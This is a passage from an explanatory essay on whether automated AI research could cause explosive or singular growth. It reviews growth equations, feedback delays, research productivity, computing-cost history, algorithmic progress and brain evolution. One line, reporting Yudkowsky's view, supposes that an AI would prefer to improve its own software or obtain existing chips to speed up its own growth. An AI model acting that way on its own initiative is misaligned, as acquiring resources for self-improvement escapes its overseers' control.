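These cases do not match the three values of φ. In a reactor with a constant k above 1, growth is exponential however large k is. It would be superexponential only if k rose as the AI improved, or if each trip round the loop became shorter. With k below 1, the gains add up to a finite total, whereas with a φ below 1, such as 0.5, technology still grows without limit. Yudkowsky's scheme leaves the shape of the curve vague, but it includes the length of the loop, which dA/dt = c·A^φ omits.

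### Why infinity requires ever-shorter loops

That equation treats feedback as instantaneous, so any gain in A immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In reality, a better AI system must be designed, trained and deployed before it can help build its successor. The central argument of Ord's paper is that this delay changes which curves are possible.

Suppose each trip round the loop adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five trips, 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A stays finite after any finite number of trips. If feedback were instantaneous, A would reach infinity under the same rule (φ = 2) in the time that one trip takes.

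So A can reach infinity by a finite date only if infinitely many trips fit in before that date, which requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. It must also shrink fast enough for the generation times to add up to a finite total. Halving with every trip is fast enough, but shrinking to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first generation time is not. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when this total is finite and A grows beyond every bound as the trips continue.

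Doing better on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In Ord's example, a loop that multiplies A by 2^A on every trip never reaches infinity if the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* units of time. A second loop adds only 1/*n* to A on its *n*th trip, but it does reach infinity, after about 100 units of time, because that trip takes 1/*n*^1.01. The result depends on the generation time, which is how long each trip takes, and not on the more familiar doubling time, which can fall to zero simply because each trip brings larger gains.

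Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to be able to shrink indefinitely. An AI can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and instructions) in seconds. Improving pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fastest improvement loops change only a small part of the system and should soon run out of gains if the rest stays the same. He therefore finds it plausible that growth would be exponential at human speed, become superexponential while automation shortens the loop, return to exponential at machine speed once the loop can get no shorter, and finally level off.

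Some curves also outgrow every exponential but stay finite at every date, even when feedback is instantaneous. If dA/dt = A·log(A) and A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2, 1.1 million at time 3 and 27 quadrillion at time 4. Ord suggests this could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number because they learn a little from one another. Their combined output is then proportional to A·log(A). When φ is a fixed exponent, growth cannot fall between exponential and singular, so forecasters who use that equation exclude these curves before looking at any data. With instantaneous feedback, the curves occupy only a narrow range, and a small increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would push growth out of it. Any superexponential loop with a fixed generation time produces such a curve.

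An accelerating trend does not necessarily lead to a singularity. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would never reach infinity, but a forecaster who used the fixed-exponent equation would infer a singularity from those three months.

Ord's result also partly resolves the problem of units. Singular growth still shows up on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm reaches infinity on the same date. But some measures reach infinity when the underlying ability does not. For example, if a system's error rate falls to zero, its average time between failures becomes infinite, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes. Ord warns that METR's time horizon resembles such a measure. A model with an infinite horizon would complete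 the kinds of task in METR's tests without failing, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

None of this makes rapid growth less likely over the range that matters to people. In the example above, five passes through the loop multiply A by more than three million. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

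### A threshold with a delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also puts a delay in the loop but looks at the effect of one small improvement. His model has a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. To calculate it, he starts with the recursive gain, which is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. He multiplies this by the share of the gain that survives review, testing and integration into the next system, then divides by how much harder the improvement makes further progress.

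For example, suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 6 per cent, but only half of that gain is realised, and it makes further progress 2 per cent harder. The reproduction number is 6 × 0.5 ÷ 2, or 1.5. Because this is above 1, the improvement's effects grow with each development cycle. If further progress became 4 per cent harder instead, the number would be 0.75 and the effects would die away. When AI does all the research and the full gain is realised, the reproduction number equals λ/β, the returns to research, so the threshold is the same as in Jones's model.

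The reproduction number does not depend on the general speed of research. A laboratory that doubles its staff and chips may progress faster and still remain below the threshold. Nor does the number alone determine how fast the amplification happens, which is limited by the delay between an improvement and its effect on research. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect can double no more often than about every ten months, however much effort the laboratory adds. With a delay of one month, it could double about every seven weeks.

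Amplification is very slow near the threshold, so a laboratory could cross it without anyone noticing. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. This is another reason a graph of benchmark scores cannot establish whether such a loop exists.

He also simulates research that has a fixed limit and becomes steadily harder as AI approaches it. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level competence, halfway to the limit, and superintelligence four-fifths of the way. Only the recursive gain differs between the runs.

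| Recursive gain | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a gain of 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback. With a gain of 15, the interval between AGI and superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. In every run, the reproduction number ends below 1 because growing difficulty eventually outweighs any finite gain. A new research paradigm could move the limit and start another burst.

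Burtsev makes clear that these dates are not forecasts. He chose the 24-year baseline to match a survey in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050, and nobody has measured the recursive gain. The runs do show how strongly the result depends on that gain.

### Loops that pass through other sectors

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still contribute to explosive growth if it feeds other loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive.

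Suppose that a one per cent advance in either software or chips raises the speed of its own progress by 0.7 per cent and the speed of the other's by 0.4 per cent. If only one of them advanced, its growth rate would fall, because its speed would rise by less than its level. But when both advance by one per cent, the speed of each rises by 1.1 per cent, so both growth rates rise. In larger networks, growth rates rise if the dominant eigenvalue of the table of these effects, which summarises the combined strength of all the feedback loops, exceeds 1. In this example it is 1.1.

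Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough.

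Self-sustaining acceleration is defined with a fixed supply of chips. This result answers a different question, because growth in the network model can add to that supply. The additional loops make an explosion easier to reach in principle, but some of them depend on construction and manufacturing, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop. The model is also continuous, so Ord's argument applies to it, and "singularity" here is best understood as very fast growth until some delay or limit slows it.

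Burtsev applies similar mathematics to competing laboratories. Each may be below the threshold while the industry is above it, because the laboratories use one another's advances. An estimate from inside a single company could therefore miss an explosion across the industry.

### Why the exponent may change

So far φ has mostly been a constant, but the process it summarises may change. AI may be much better at improving some parts of AI development than others, and this leads to what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts.

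Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes and that AI can improve only one of them. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, their computing costs are 1/A₁ and 1/A₂, and the overall efficiency A follows from adding the costs:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose both efficiencies start at 2, so each process takes half a unit and A is 1. AI then repeatedly doubles A₂ while A₁ stays at 2.

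| A₂ | Cost of the process that AI improves | Total cost | A | Gain in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 32 | 0.03125 | 0.53125 | 1.88 | 6% |

Even if A₂ became infinite, A could not exceed 2. Someone who measured the feedback early in such a spurt could correctly find that growth was accelerating and still be wrong about what would follow. The spurt would resume only if AI also learned to improve the other process.

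A process may also be close to a natural limit. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If they already use 50 per cent of the chip's capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much more. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when engineers want an existing model to run faster, and less in the design of new model architectures, where checking takes far more. If they are right, the early gains from AI research will tend to come from the processes that are easiest for AI to improve, and measurements of those gains will overstate how long the acceleration can last.

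Acceleration could also be confined to narrow skills. The loop requires only that AI become better at finding algorithmic improvements, a skill that Cunningham and colleagues separate from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Algorithmic efficiency might accelerate while each further gain improved the broad abilities less than the last, for instance because the data needed to train them were scarce. They find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, though they concede that they separate the two kinds of ability too sharply. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and might later spread further.

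In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates growth in the share of research tasks AI can do from growth in its efficiency at the tasks it can already do. The slower of the two determines growth in the long run. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Automating more tasks without improving efficiency spreads the same chips across more work, so each task gets less computing power.

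In this model, an explosion can occur without full automation, provided the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking fast enough. In the extreme case where no task can make up for another, Thorstad's tenfold limit applies when AI does 90 per cent of the tasks. The limit rises to a hundredfold at 99 per cent and a thousandfold at 99.9 per cent, and it can keep rising for ever without AI doing everything. It is uncertain whether both kinds of progress are fast enough, and an explosion occurs in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations.

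The effect of additional researchers may change too. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that the usual equations keep λ constant, so that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion however many researchers there already are. These equations imply that, with enough researchers, technology could advance arbitrarily fast. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. He argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means of dividing, coordinating and combining the work.

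If those means improve at least as fast as effort grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than effort but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks automated research would probably produce a technological explosion. Copies of an AI can share code and results without years of training, so switching from human to machine researchers might cause a large one-off jump in how many can usefully work together. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and observing when extra agents stop helping.

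### What the equations leave open

Each of the four shapes follows from some choice of exponents, delays and limits, and nothing in the equations favours one choice over another. Measuring the exponents would help, but it could not settle whether growth is singular. Ord points out that this depends on the whole path from the present level of A to infinity, and any measurement covers only a finite stretch. Feedback could also strengthen or weaken later. An elasticity above 1 is evidence of acceleration only over the range where it was measured. That would still be important, because even a short period of self-sustaining acceleration could make AI much more capable. Extending the result beyond that range requires an assumption about how the exponents will change, which is the same kind of assumption that sceptics question.

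The equations are more useful for deciding what to measure. Ord proposes that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining. Burtsev would add the share of AI-generated improvements that survive into the next system. Yudkowsky wanted each side in the debate to write down its curve of returns so everyone could see which historical observations would disprove it.

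## What the history of computing shows

Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, and economists have measured both the results and the research behind them. These measurements can supply values for the growth equations, but only for a feedback loop in which people did the research.

### The cost of calculation since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) estimated that the price of computing power fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. He collected data on 253 devices and measured computing power relative to calculation by hand, which he set at one. A person has about that much power if they take seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He compared the earliest machines mainly by how fast they could add, and later ones by linking a series of benchmark tests.

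Very little of that fall came before the Second World War. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with an adding machine was six times as fast as one without. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan. Nordhaus found that the trend broke in about 1944, as relays and then vacuum tubes replaced mechanical parts. The table gives his fitted rates of decline, which are logarithmic, so a rate of 69 per cent halves the cost in a year.

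| Period | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 116 years |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

The first row is the least certain. Estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three, and in another of Nordhaus's averages, pre-war progress is about 3 per cent a year, close to the rate for the economy as a whole.

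These rates make it possible to test extrapolation. Suppose three forecasters had each taken the most recent rate and extended it to 2005.

| Year of forecast | Predicted fall in cost by 2005 | Fall on Nordhaus's fitted rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 1.4-fold | 1.5 trillion-fold |
| 1955 | 6 billion-fold | 17 billion-fold |
| 1985 | 75-fold | 740,000-fold |

The forecaster of 1945 had almost a century of data and would have been wrong by a factor of a trillion, because electronics replaced the process that had generated the data, as sceptics would predict. The forecaster of 1955 had only ten years of data and would have come within a factor of three over half a century, partly by luck, because a slow decade and two fast ones roughly cancelled out. The forecaster of 1985 would have guessed too low by a factor of about 10,000, although the microprocessor was already 14 years old and no new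 kind of machine was about to replace it. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. So even when a process seems to stay the same, its rate can triple from one decade to the next, and forecasting errors compound quickly.

### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors per square inch of chip had doubled every year. A decade later he predicted a slower pace, with a doubling every 18 months according to Nordhaus, or every two years according to most accounts. Computing had already been getting cheaper at a similar pace for two decades before 1965, so Moore's law describes one part of a longer trend. The law describes transistor density rather than performance, and between 1982 and 2001 computing power grew 18 per cent a year faster than the law would imply.

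For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster ones. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers halve a transistor's length, width and operating voltage, it can switch twice as often. Its power consumption is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), the square of its voltage and its switching frequency, so power falls to ½ × ¼ × 2, or a quarter. Four of the new transistors fit where one used to be, so a chip of the same size can hold four times as many, each running twice as fast, without producing more heat.

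This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, ended in the mid-2000s. Below a certain voltage, transistors leak too much current when they are off, so engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Without lower voltages, faster switching would have overheated the chips. Yudkowsky writes that growth in serial speed, the rate at which a processor performs one step after another, broke down in 2004. He noted in 2013 that transistor density was still on its old trend. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Serial speed therefore leveled off while transistor density kept growing exponentially, and a forecaster in 2000 would have needed to know which measure mattered.

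The cost of computation followed yet another path. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) took new types of chip and cloud computing into account and found that cost kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s and has fallen more slowly since.

The computing power used for AI has grown much faster than any of these trends. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Even in the fastest decade in Nordhaus's data, a fixed budget bought about 2.1 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Most of the recent growth must therefore come from larger budgets and longer training runs. Spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, so this curve depends on investment as well as technical progress.

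### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil turned the long record into a general law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present. He claimed that technology improves exponentially and that the rate of improvement also grows exponentially, so that the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account, reports that he expected AI to be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and people to multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines. It also reports his claim that the trend makes this second event, which he called the Singularity, inevitable.

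Kurzweil's curve is superexponential but has no mathematical singularity. If a quantity's growth rate itself grows exponentially, the quantity follows the equation dA/dt = A·log(A), or a rescaled version of it, and stays finite at every date. Kurzweil's Singularity is a time when change becomes too fast for people to comprehend, and the equation does not determine when that happens.

Kurzweil (2002), in *The future of accelerating intelligence*, plotted 49 famous computing devices from the previous century. He concluded that the growth in computing began long before integrated circuits and continued through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he said that computing per dollar took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle, and less than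 one year by the time he spoke. He attributed this acceleration to people putting more resources into a technology as it becomes better value.

Nordhaus's larger data set supports part of this account. Rapid progress began before Moore's law and continued through the change from tubes to transistors and then to microprocessors. His average rates imply doubling times of about 1.9 years between 1945 and 1980 and 1.1 years after 1980, which roughly match Kurzweil's last two figures. But his early rate of 3 per cent a year implies a doubling time of 23 years, not the three years in Kurzweil's first figure. Nordhaus's data therefore look like a sudden break followed by fast, uneven growth, rather than Kurzweil's smooth acceleration across the century. Without the early acceleration, Kurzweil's law has only one speed-up after 1945 to support it, which is too little to distinguish a double exponential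 from a couple of decades of unusually fast progress.

Critics also object that his date of 2045 assumes that Moore's law will continue. Big Think's *What’s the Big Idea?* mentions the physicist Michio Kaku, who said that silicon transistors will eventually stop getting smaller or faster. Kurzweil answers that Moore's law was only the fifth technology in the series and that another, such as three-dimensional circuits, will replace it. The earlier replacements support him, but in Nordhaus's data relays date from 1939, vacuum tubes from 1942, transistors from 1956 and microprocessors from 1971. All of the replacements in the fast period came within about thirty years, and nothing has replaced silicon microprocessors in the more than fifty years since.

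Kurzweil's other well-known evidence, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone occurred, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, as they would if events were coming ever faster, but a list that favours recent events can produce the same line without any acceleration. Suppose a historian remembers recent events in more detail and lists one from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which make a straight line on these axes. The gaps also shrink towards zero at the date of writing, so a historian in 1500 who chose events in the same way would have found them converging on 1500. Combining several people's lists does not remove the problem if they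 all remember recent events better. The computing data are much stronger evidence, because the price and speed of a machine don't depend on anyone's sense of what was important.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

A record of falling costs does not show how much research was needed to achieve them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research effort for many products, firms and industries. Because research uses technicians and equipment as well as scientists, they divided research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of the technology divided by this number. For chips, they added up the relevant research spending of semiconductor companies and the firms that make their equipment.

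Research quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is it getting harder for research to boost productivity* (2020) found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling about every two years, but each researcher contributed a smaller and smaller share of that steady growth. The quoted passage puts the fall in research productivity at 7 per cent a year, which halves it about every ten years.

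Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern beyond chips, in crop yields, medical research and data on individual companies. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort must double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund (2020) that applied the method outside the United States and also found falling research productivity.

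One objection is that the definition assumes exponential growth is normal. An earlier version of the paper put the rise in researchers at 25-fold, and a comment on it in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* noted that chips had by then become 32 million times denser. According to the comment, it is unsurprising that doubling density again, from 32 million to 64 million times the original, would take 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling. Measured in transistors instead of percentages, each researcher's productivity had risen more than a million-fold. "Harder" does depend on the unit, but the finding is still useful because we need to know what it takes to sustain a constant percentage rate to judge whether exponential growth can continue.

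Evidence also suggests that something other than scarce ideas holds back the economy-wide figures. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study of US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, based on census data. The study found that an extra unit of research raised productivity more at the end of the period than at the beginning, but that rivals also made a company's discoveries obsolete faster. If this is correct, part of the apparent decline comes from companies overtaking one another rather than from a shrinking stock of ideas. This explanation seems less relevant to chip density, which measures the progress of the whole industry.

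### The same figures read as acceleration

The figures for chips can also support the opposite conclusion. Doubling every two years is logarithmic growth of about 35 per cent a year. Since density grew steadily while research productivity fell by 7 per cent a year, research effort must have grown by about 7 per cent a year. Research effort rose 18-fold over the four decades or so after 1971, which gives the same rate. Dividing the growth of the technology by the growth of research effort gives the returns to research, which were therefore 35 ÷ 7, or about 5.

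Each doubling of chip density required only about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before. Over 21 doublings, those increases compound to about 18-fold, while chips became two million times as dense. If the number of researchers had doubled each time density did, it would have grown far faster than the problems became harder, and progress would have accelerated.

The two readings are consistent. Research productivity shows how the output of each researcher changed, while returns to research show whether more researchers could have made up for the decline. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay explaining the paper to non-economists, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that whether progress stagnates also depends on how fast research effort grows.

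Returns of 5 are unusually high. In the US economy, research effort had to grow by about 5 per cent a year to sustain growth of about 2 per cent, so the returns were around 0.4. If an automated workforce grew only in proportion to that technology, its growth rate would fall. Chips are also famous because their progress lasted so long, so a forecaster who models AI on them is choosing one of the best cases on record.

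The figure of 5 also depends on the unit of measurement. The length of a transistor halves when density quadruples, so measuring length would give returns of only 2.5. For a feedback loop, the relevant unit is how many AI researchers a given budget can run, and density is only a rough guide to that. The figure may also leave out some of the research effort, because dividing spending by wages treats a dollar spent on computers like a dollar spent on staff. A dollar bought far more computing in 2014 than in 1971, so if those computers did much to keep density growing, the true research input grew faster than 7 per cent a year and the returns were lower. Finally, Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep pace with what the industry expected from Moore's law. In that case, the curve is smooth partly because Intel was aiming for a target, and the difficulty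 of the problems may have been much less regular than the results.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked what happens if computing speeds double every two years and AIs running on those computers do the research, a question he had first asked as a teenager. In the resulting speed explosion, which Chalmers quotes, each doubling takes two years of the researchers' own time but half as much calendar time as the one before, so the calendar times of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to 4 years. Yudkowsky's 2013 version starts with an 18-month doubling and reaches infinity after 36 months.

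In these versions, researchers move to faster chips only when a doubling is complete. If every small improvement speeds them up immediately, computing speed *v* follows dv/dt = c·v², which is the basic growth equation with φ = 2. With an initial doubling time of two years, *v* reaches infinity after 2.9 years.

The argument assumes that a constant number of human researchers produced Moore's law, which Bloom and colleagues showed to be false. In this model, accounting for the growing difficulty of finding ideas delays a singularity in chips but does not prevent it. The corrected calculation assumes that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to density, that each doubling of density requires 15 per cent more researchers than the last, and that twice as many researchers work twice as fast. The exponent then falls from 2 to 1.8, and density becomes infinite after 3.6 years instead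 of 2.9. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number speeds up progress by only 41 per cent, and each doubling of density still requires 15 per cent more researchers, the exponent falls to 1.4 and density becomes infinite after 7.2 years.

Factories and experiments matter much more. A chip design has to become a physical object, which the thought experiment ignores by treating research as pure thinking. Engineers build a production line, send silicon wafers through hundreds of steps over several weeks or months, measure the results and try again. If half of each two-year generation is thinking and the other half is building and testing, the doublings take 24 months, 18, 15, 13.5 and so on, approaching 12. Growth accelerates for a while, then settles into an exponential at twice the old rate. If only a tenth of the time is fixed, the doubling time approaches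 2.4 months, so computing power grows 32-fold a year. That would transform the world, but computing power would remain finite because generation times can't shrink to zero. AI researchers might shorten the fixed part too, for example by replacing some experiments with simulations, but they probably couldn't eliminate it.

Capital is another constraint. A leading chip factory costs more than ten billion dollars, and its owner normally needs years of sales to recover the money. If new chips came out every few months, each factory would be obsolete long before it paid for itself. Investors might still fund new factories if the chips were valuable enough, but the builders would also have to get machines, power and skilled workers at the same pace.

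The end of Dennard scaling also complicates the original argument, which depends on each researcher thinking faster. That depends partly on serial speed, which has barely risen since about 2004. More transistors can still speed up an AI when its calculations can run in parallel, but at some point they only allow more AIs to run at once. Yudkowsky ranked extra minds below faster ones. He notes that Intel spent only about 17 per cent of its sales on research and could have doubled its staff, but evidently did not expect this to halve the time between chip generations.

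In 2013 Yudkowsky conceded that the argument might not hold up as a quantitative estimate. He saw it as a hint that research should go much faster if researchers could use their results to speed themselves up. He argued that it would take a strange coincidence for chips to become much harder to improve just when AIs began to design them. This is persuasive about the difficulty of improving chips, but construction delays could slow progress without any such coincidence because they already exist. They matter more as thinking takes up less of the total time.

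By then he no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role in an intelligence explosion, because each cycle of investment takes too long. An investment that returns 1.001-fold in an hour, if it can be repeated every hour, returns more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns 100-fold in a year. An AI would therefore prefer to improve its software or obtain existing chips before waiting for a new factory.

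### Computers that helped to design computers

If computers help to improve computers, some acceleration should already be visible. By Nordhaus's fitted rates, the cost of computing fell nearly eight billion-fold between about 1950 and 2000, and over that period engineers came to depend on computers for almost every stage of chip design. Yet the yearly rate of progress rose only from 45 per cent in the first decade to 61 per cent in the last. In the basic growth equation, where an exponent of 1 means exponential growth, this corresponds to an exponent of about 1.01. The excess over 1 includes the effect of a growing research workforce, and data ending with the slow decade after 1975 would have given an exponent below 1.

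So better tools did not, by themselves, produce anything like singular growth. Yudkowsky reached a similar view in *Sustained Strong Recursion* by imagining Intel's engineers with computers from other years. If they had only machines from 1998, he thought, their progress would not drop to the 1998 level. If they had machines from ten years in the future, but not the knowledge of how to build them, Moore's law would not run ten times as fast. He admitted that he could not really answer the question because he did not work at Intel. But the broad point is plausible, because a faster computer only speeds up the part of an engineer's work spent waiting for a computer.

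People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that human labour remained the limiting input. A design program could check a billion transistors overnight, but someone still had to decide what to build and work out why a test had failed. The number of people who could do this grew by about 7 per cent a year, while computing power grew many times faster. If the scarcest input to a feedback loop grows slowly, the loop should produce steady growth, however much the other inputs improve. On this view, chip design was only partly automated, so its history is weak evidence about what would happen if machines did the remaining work.

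The reply is sound, but it weakens the thought experiment as well as the objection. If the scarcest input determined the pace in the past, it will also determine the pace once AI has replaced the engineers, and that input may then be factories or experiments. The historical record suggests that machines can take over much of the work in a research process without greatly changing its growth rate, as long as something essential still grows slowly.

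### Gains from better algorithms

Software avoids many of the delays of chip manufacturing, so the history of algorithms may be a better guide to rapid self-redesign. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) examined progress in fields including game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation and machine learning. The data were often noisy, but many of the fields improved quickly. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from better hardware. The improvements were mostly small and formed fairly smooth curves over periods of years. There was no sign that a single discovery usually transformed a field.

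Computer chess is the most familiar example. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated about 2,700 Elo points. Yudkowsky reports that a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary desktop processor that performed 2.4 billion operations a second. A player with a 500-point lead should win about 95 per cent of the points in a match. The two machines are hard to compare directly because Deep Blue also used hundreds of chips built specially for chess, but much of the improvement came from software. Yudkowsky says that a modern chess program on a ten-year-old computer plays better than a ten-year-old program on a modern computer, even though enthusiasts put far less effort into chess programs than Intel puts into chips.

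Princeton CITP notes that the Elo ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years, while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. But on the Elo scale, a linear rise means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

These gains show that algorithms can improve about as fast as hardware without any new factories. They are weaker evidence about whether the improvement would sustain itself. The two sources of progress are not fully separate, because better hardware let programmers run more tests and try methods that had once been too slow. Estimating the returns to research would also require data on how fast research effort grew. Bloom and colleagues had that data for chips, but nobody counted the hours of chess programmers, many of whom were hobbyists.

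## What the growth of brains, populations and knowledge shows

Rapid progress in computing is less than a century old. Three longer records bear on the same question: the evolution of the human brain, the growth of world population and output, and the advance of science. Each involves some kind of feedback, and people have used each to argue both for and against an intelligence explosion.

### Brain size and natural selection

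Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same anatomy, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky concludes that improvements to a mind do not bring sharply diminishing returns. He thinks size explains little of the difference, because natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly. If a larger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early apelike ancestor, into a human, the change would probably have taken much less time, so most of the gain must have come from better wiring. But the record still counts against the idea that each step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, because millions of years of progress needed only about a fourfold increase in brain size.

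He next argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that did the old work with less energy. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew as their wiring improved, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. Economists have observed the same thing with lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on it overall.

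The timing supports the same conclusion. Yudkowsky puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and the later *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken longer, unless it was a much smaller one. He admits that fossils are a poor measure of mental ability. He also thinks selection for intelligence probably grew stronger as our ancestors came to compete mainly by using their brains, which could explain the apparent acceleration without improvements becoming any easier.

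Population genetics limits how far returns could have fallen. If a mutation makes its bearers a fraction *s* more successful at reproducing, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2*s*. In a population of *N*, spreading takes about 2·ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With 500,000 individuals, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance is 0.6 per cent and the time is about 8,750 generations. So if the reproductive benefit of each improvement had fallen to a tenth, brain evolution would have slowed greatly.

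The weakness of this argument is that reproductive success is not the same as ability. Yudkowsky concedes that the two could diverge if, for example, everyone wanted the cleverest available mate. Competition can have a similar effect, because a person needs only a slight edge to outwit a rival, and that edge may help just as much when both are very clever. Selection could therefore have stayed strong while each step added less ability than the last. The fossil record is reasonable evidence that there was no wall just below the human level, but we cannot tell from it how large the steps were or whether they would continue above that level.

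### Brains or culture

Another explanation is that human achievements come mostly from culture. Chimpanzees pass on little of what they learn, whereas people with language can build on the discoveries of millions of others over thousands of years. One human and one chimpanzee may then differ much less than the Moon landing suggests. If the main gain came from crossing a threshold for accumulating knowledge, humans have already crossed it, and a smarter machine might not gain anything comparable.

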